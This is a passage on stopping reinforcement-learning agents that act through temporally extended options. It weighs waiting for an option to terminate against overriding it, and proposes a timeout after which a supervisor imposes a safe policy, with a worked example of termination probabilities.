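Waiting for an option to end before stopping the agent makes most sense when the option is short and a designer has checked the states in which it ends. For example, letting a car finish moving into a clear lane is safer than stopping it across two lanes. Waiting also means the supervisor doesn't leave the agent with a half-finished option to resume, since the agent would choose a new option at that point anyway.

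Relying on an option to end is much riskier when the agent has learned β from reward. If β is 0.001 throughout an option, the average wait is 1,000 steps. The fault that makes a stop necessary may also prevent the option from ending. For example, a robot that mistakes an open door for a shut one keeps pulling at it because the same mistake keeps β at 0. Other harms, such as the delivery agent crossing the yard, begin and end within a single option.

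A supervisor can give an option time to end by itself without relying on it to do so. For example, a separate program could give the active option 10 steps to finish and then impose a safe policy. If the probability of ending at each step is β = 0.1, about 65% of options would end by themselves in that time, and the program would override the other 35%. In an emergency, it would override the option immediately.
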